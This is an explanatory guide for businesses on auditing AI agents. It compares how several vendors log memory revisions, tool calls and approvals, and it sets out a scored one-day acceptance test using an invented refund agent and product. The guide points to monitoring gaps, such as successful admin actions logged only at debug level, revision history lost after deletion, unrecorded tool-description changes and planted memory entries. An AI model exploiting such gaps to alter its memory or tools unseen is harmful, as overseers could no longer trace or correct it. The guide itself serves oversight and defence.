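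Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists the fields of a memory revision, which include the text, the creation and expiry times, and labels. When the service has merged new information into an existing memory, the revision also includes the information extracted before the merge, so an investigator can see what went into it. There is no dedicated field for who made the change or for its approval. An application can put these in the labels when it asks the service to generate memories, but the labels are then only as reliable as the application.

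The main danger is deletion. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* says that a memory's history stays accessible for up to 48 hours after someone deletes the memory. In the invented shop, the finance manager did not discover the mistaken September 14 refund until October 1. If an administrator had deleted the misleading memory on the day of the refund, its history would have been inaccessible by September 16. Google Cloud turns revisions on by default but lets developers disable them. A buyer should copy revisions to a separate store as they appear, and test whether disabling revisions leaves a record.

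Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes nine types of event, including approvals and every tool call with its arguments and result. For a refund agent, these records would show the amount, the order and whether a person had approved the payment. The fields listed for a model call include the model and the number of tokens but not the text of the prompt, so an investigator might know what the agent did without knowing which memory it relied on. If the agent looks up memories through a tool, the lookup could appear as a tool call, and a buyer can easily check whether it does.

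Solace, by contrast, keeps customers' data out of its audit records by never including tool arguments, prompts or responses, according to its *Managing Audit and Compliance*. The records of a $3,000 refund and a $3 refund would look alike, apart from details such as the session and the time. The buyer would have to get the amounts from the payment company.

The log levels described in Solace's guide could matter more in practice. The software logs refused access attempts as warnings but successful ones at the "debug" level, and audit records have no level threshold of their own. A company that discards debug messages, as many do to save space, would keep the record of an administrator who tried and failed to use a control function but lose the record of one who succeeded. Records of completed tool calls are less likely to be lost because they are logged at the ordinary "info" level.

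Solace also numbers its audit records within each running process, so a missing number can reveal a lost record, except at the end of the sequence. It doesn't hash or seal the records, so whether anyone can alter them later depends on the customer's own log store.

### A one-day acceptance test

A buyer can check most of this in a day with a trial account and a test agent. Documentation is not enough, as the missing records in Copilot Studio showed. The test goes as follows:

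1. Decide in advance what the product must be able to show, and save copies of the agent's memories, tool definitions and permissions.
2. In the morning, make one edit of each kind and note the exact time, the old text and the new text. Have the agent answer one question that depends on a stored memory.
3. In the afternoon, ask the vendor for every change to the agent's state since the morning, and for the memories used in that one session. Don't tell the vendor what the edits were, because its staff could then write the answer from the buyer's list. If the vendor's logs can take a day to fill, make the edits the day before.
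4. Compare the reply with the notes and score each edit.

Each edit earns one point for each of five items:

- **Text:** the old and new wording, or the single wording if the edit created or deleted something
- **Author:** the person or program, and the route used
- **Time:** correct to the minute
- **Approval:** the decision that authorised the edit
- **Notice:** a message that reached the responsible person before the buyer asked for the records

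Approval and notice don't apply to a customer's own preference or to a retrieval. For a retrieval, "text" means the exact version the model received, and "author" means the agent and session.

Here is a result for an invented product called Tallyhost, tested with the refund agent:

| Test | Text | Author | Time | Approval | Notice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator rewrites the refund limit in memory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
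| Test customer states a preferred courier | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 3/3 |
| Consolidation job merges two entries | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Agent retrieves the refund limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2/3 |
| Test server rewords a tool's description | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/5 |
| Test server adds an argument to a tool | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Developer raises the payment limit and restores it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/5 |
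| Administrator deletes a test entry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |

Tallyhost scores 21 of 36 points, or 58%, but the total is a poor basis for a decision because a perfect record of permission changes doesn't make up for a missing record of a reworded tool. If the shop had decided beforehand that every test must earn the points for text, author and time, Tallyhost would have passed only four of the eight tests.

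The shop could work around some of these failures. Pinning the tool definitions in its own software would cover both tool changes. For the retrieval, Tallyhost returned the entry's identifier and the time but not the version. An investigator could usually work out which version was current, because Tallyhost keeps the old and new text of edits made in the console. This wouldn't work for merged entries, because their earlier wording is gone. The shop should ask Tallyhost to keep the originals, or switch off the consolidation job until it does.

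Before finishing the test, the buyer should try to change and delete a log record using every account it controls, including the agent's, and should repeat all of it after major updates.

A one-day trial can't show how long the vendor keeps its records, so the contract has to state the retention period. Six months of records would have been enough to trace the invented shop's merged refund rule, which the consolidation job wrote in June and the investigator traced in October. That period would be too short for a planted entry that no question triggers until a year later.
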